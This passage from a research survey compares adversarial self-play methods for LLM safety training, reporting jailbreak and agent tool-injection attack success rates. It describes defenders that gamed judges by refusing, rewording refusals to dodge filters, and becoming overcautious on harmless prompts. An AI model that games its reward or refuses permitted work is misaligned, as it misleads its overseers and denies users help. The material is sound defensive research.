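Neither theorem helps if the judge is wrong. The attacker gains nothing from a harmful answer that the judge rates as safe, so the defender may keep giving that answer at equilibrium. Judges also disagree with each other: Ma and colleagues' own toxicity model rated some answers about political news as harmful, while Perspective API, a widely used detector, did not flag them. Their defender also earned high rewards by refusing to talk. When Ma and colleagues tried to filter out refusals by their typical wording, the defender learned to use other wordings. A judge that is accurate on ordinary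 answers can therefore still provide a poor payoff, because training favors answers that the judge rates wrongly.

To check whether the gains depended on the choice of judge, Liu and colleagues trained the same model with a second judge and scored it with the first. It was slightly safer on eight of eleven measures than the model trained with the first judge. So the gains aren't just a result of one judge's errors, though two judges can make the same errors.

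### Self-play and separate models

In Self-RedTeam, a method by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender against its current self. Half of the seed prompts are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing them. The training game isn't exactly zero-sum, because it includes small extra rewards, such as one for keeping to the required format. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, training reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, from 74% to 37%. X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns and adapts to the model, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. Self-RedTeam had trained only on single prompts, so its game didn't include multi-turn attacks.

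Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the players should have separate weights and that their payoffs shouldn't be exact opposites. In a zero-sum game, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker wins only if the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), by contrast, converts a judge's score from 1 to 5 into opposed rewards, partly to stop both players from raising their rewards at the same time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, train their agents to collaborate instead.

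Paulus and colleagues write that their game, AdvGame, has a unique equilibrium because the best response to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. This is true if the defender can tell from the prompt whether the request is harmful. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best response depends on how often it comes from each, just as the best label for the point 0 in the three-point example depends on which points the attacker moves there.

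AdvGame gave much larger gains than Self-RedTeam on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table shows how often four attacks succeeded on the same set of harmful requests. PAIR and TAP search for readable prompts, while GCG searches for strings of tokens that needn't make sense. The last column gives the results for AdvGame's own attacker with ten attempts per request.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
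|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

These figures are evidence about the attacker's half of the gap. Neither of the readable attacks beats AdvGame's own attacker against AdvGame's defender, so there is no sign that the attacker could easily do better within the game. If unreadable prompts are allowed, the attacker gains 14 points by switching to GCG. AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam also disappears under GCG, much as an image classifier's robustness can disappear outside its perturbation set. On a Llama model, AdvGame made the defender too cautious, reducing its compliance with harmless prompts that resembled attacks from 99% to 70%.

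The most recent of these games, *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), involves agents that use tools. The attacker writes the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the data that the tools return. A judge gives the defender one point for acting safely and one for completing the legitimate part of the task, and subtracts one for each failure. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's average score. The attacker and defender start from the same eight-billion-parameter model and train together. The final attacker succeeded 93% of the time against the original defender and 50% against the final one. On Agent-SafetyBench, a separate test, the attack success rate fell from 49% to 18%.

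### Frozen, current and earlier opponents

All three groups repeated their training with an attacker that doesn't improve. The comparison for AgentSafeEvo leaves out task reweighting, which would otherwise confound the result. Each figure is an attack success rate.

| Method | Test | Original model | Attacker doesn't improve | Attacker learns too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
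| Self-RedTeam | DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| AdvGame | WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| AdvGame | HarmBench | 31.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| AgentSafeEvo | Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| AgentSafeEvo | MCP Security Bench | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% |

Training against a learning attacker is better in five rows, by 0.4 to 13 points, but any kind of adversarial training gives most of the improvement over the original model. The attacker also benefits from training against an opponent that changes. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%.

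This doesn't show whether the defender should also train against old attackers. The results of Ma and colleagues come closest to answering that. Their defender trained against one fixed attacker beat that attacker easily, with an average toxicity of −9.65, but lost to an attacker from the population, at +7.43. This comparison also uses a fixed opponent, so it doesn't show how a defender trained against the latest attacker at each stage would have done. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (2025) trains its agent against all earlier versions of the attacker to prevent cycles. A clean test would compare this method with training against the latest version alone, using the same amount of compute.

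AdvGame has a mild form of memory, since both players generate text during training with a running average of their recent weights. Without the averaging, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, a far larger effect than that of freezing the attacker. This isn't evidence for using populations, because the average is a single network. It also produces the defender's own practice answers, so steadier training could explain the whole effect.

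Old opponents matter most when the game is non-transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bighashdel and colleagues give this as a main reason to keep a population. Ma and colleagues infer that their game is non-transitive from the variance of the payoffs, which first rose and then fell. But payoffs can also vary a lot because some models are stronger than others.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSafeEvo's attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. By contrast, later attackers did better against every defender, and later defenders did better against every attacker. The last attacker and the last defender are therefore a pure equilibrium of the table of results, and a linear program could put all the probability on them. The gap within the table is 0, even though half of the attacks still succeed and a newly trained attacker might do better.

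### What carries over to classifiers

The advantage of a learning attacker matters little for ordinary adversarial training, which already computes a fresh attack before every update. It's more relevant to DONAS-AT, whose pseudocode trains each new classifier on stored perturbations. A useful experiment would be to add fresh attacks on the network being trained. Averaging the weights during training would also be easy to try, but its large effect in AdvGame may be specific to reinforcement learning with a learned judge.

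The finding that the newest models dominate probably doesn't carry over. In the tables of Sharma and *MTDeep*, no single network is best against every attack, which gives a mixture its advantage. Most of the language studies also deploy a single defender, so they don't show whether drawing one of several networks at random would help.

The gap should be easier to measure for classifiers than for language models, because a classifier's payoff is an error count and strong attacks run quickly. A developer with a finished mixture of classifiers could attack it with ARC and the other attacks for randomised ensembles, then train one new network against the final mixture of attacks. The measured gap is the classifier mixture's error rate under the first set of attacks minus the new network's error rate against the attack mixture.
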